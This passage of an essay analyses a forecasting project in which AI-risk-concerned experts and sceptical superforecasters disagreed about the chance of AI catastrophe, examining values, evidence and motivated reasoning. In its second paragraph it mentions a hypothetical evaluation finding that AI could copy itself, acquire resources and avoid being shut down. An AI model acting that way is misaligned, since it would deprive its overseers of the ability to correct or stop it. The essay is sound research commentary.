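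Nobody asked the participants how bad each outcome would be, so the project can't show how much their values differed or whether they would have disagreed about a pause. Suppose a two-year pause would remove the whole risk. At the final median probabilities, a concerned participant should accept the pause if the catastrophe would be at least as bad as a ten-year delay in the benefits of AI (2/0.20), and a sceptic should accept it if the catastrophe would be at least as bad as a delay of about 1,700 years (2/0.0012). Many people would say that extinction is worse than either delay. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. People can therefore disagree widely about the probability and still want the same policy, and someone who followed only the policy debate could miss the disagreement.

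Rosenberg and colleagues did vary the evidence. They asked participants how their forecasts would change if particular events happened by 2030, looking for events that would bring the two groups closer together. The most useful question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by then that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of the narrowing would come from the concerned participants worrying less if no such finding appeared.

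The answers also show that evidence is hard to use as a test, because participants disagreed about what some of it implied. Ten said that a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy before 2070 would make them think a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said neither. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the question would not change their forecasts at all if leading alignment researchers halved theirs, whereas for the concerned group this would be among the most informative events. An observer who assumed that everyone interpreted the evidence in the same way would mistake these differences for differences in credence or values.

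People may also not know how they would react. When participants first spent ten minutes on a question about whether AI systems would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the concerned group treated it as one of the most alarming possibilities. After about an hour's thought, their median forecast given such events was lower than their original one, though individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also often said new policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers were paying more attention.

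Values may have influenced the forecasts themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning as one possible explanation for the lack of convergence, but their project wasn't designed to test it. A commenter on the institute's summary argued that the concerned participants had more at stake, because their work is among the most important in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. This is plausible, but the sceptics also had reputations for good judgement to protect.

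Most of the project's shorter-term questions will not resolve until 2030. The closest thing to a follow-up so far is the Forecasting Research Institute's check of its 2022 tournament, from which it had recruited the sceptics. Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had. Sceptics who made this mistake have some reason to expect powerful AI sooner. It is less clear how much they should raise their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, because they already expected powerful AI this century and doubted that it would kill everyone.
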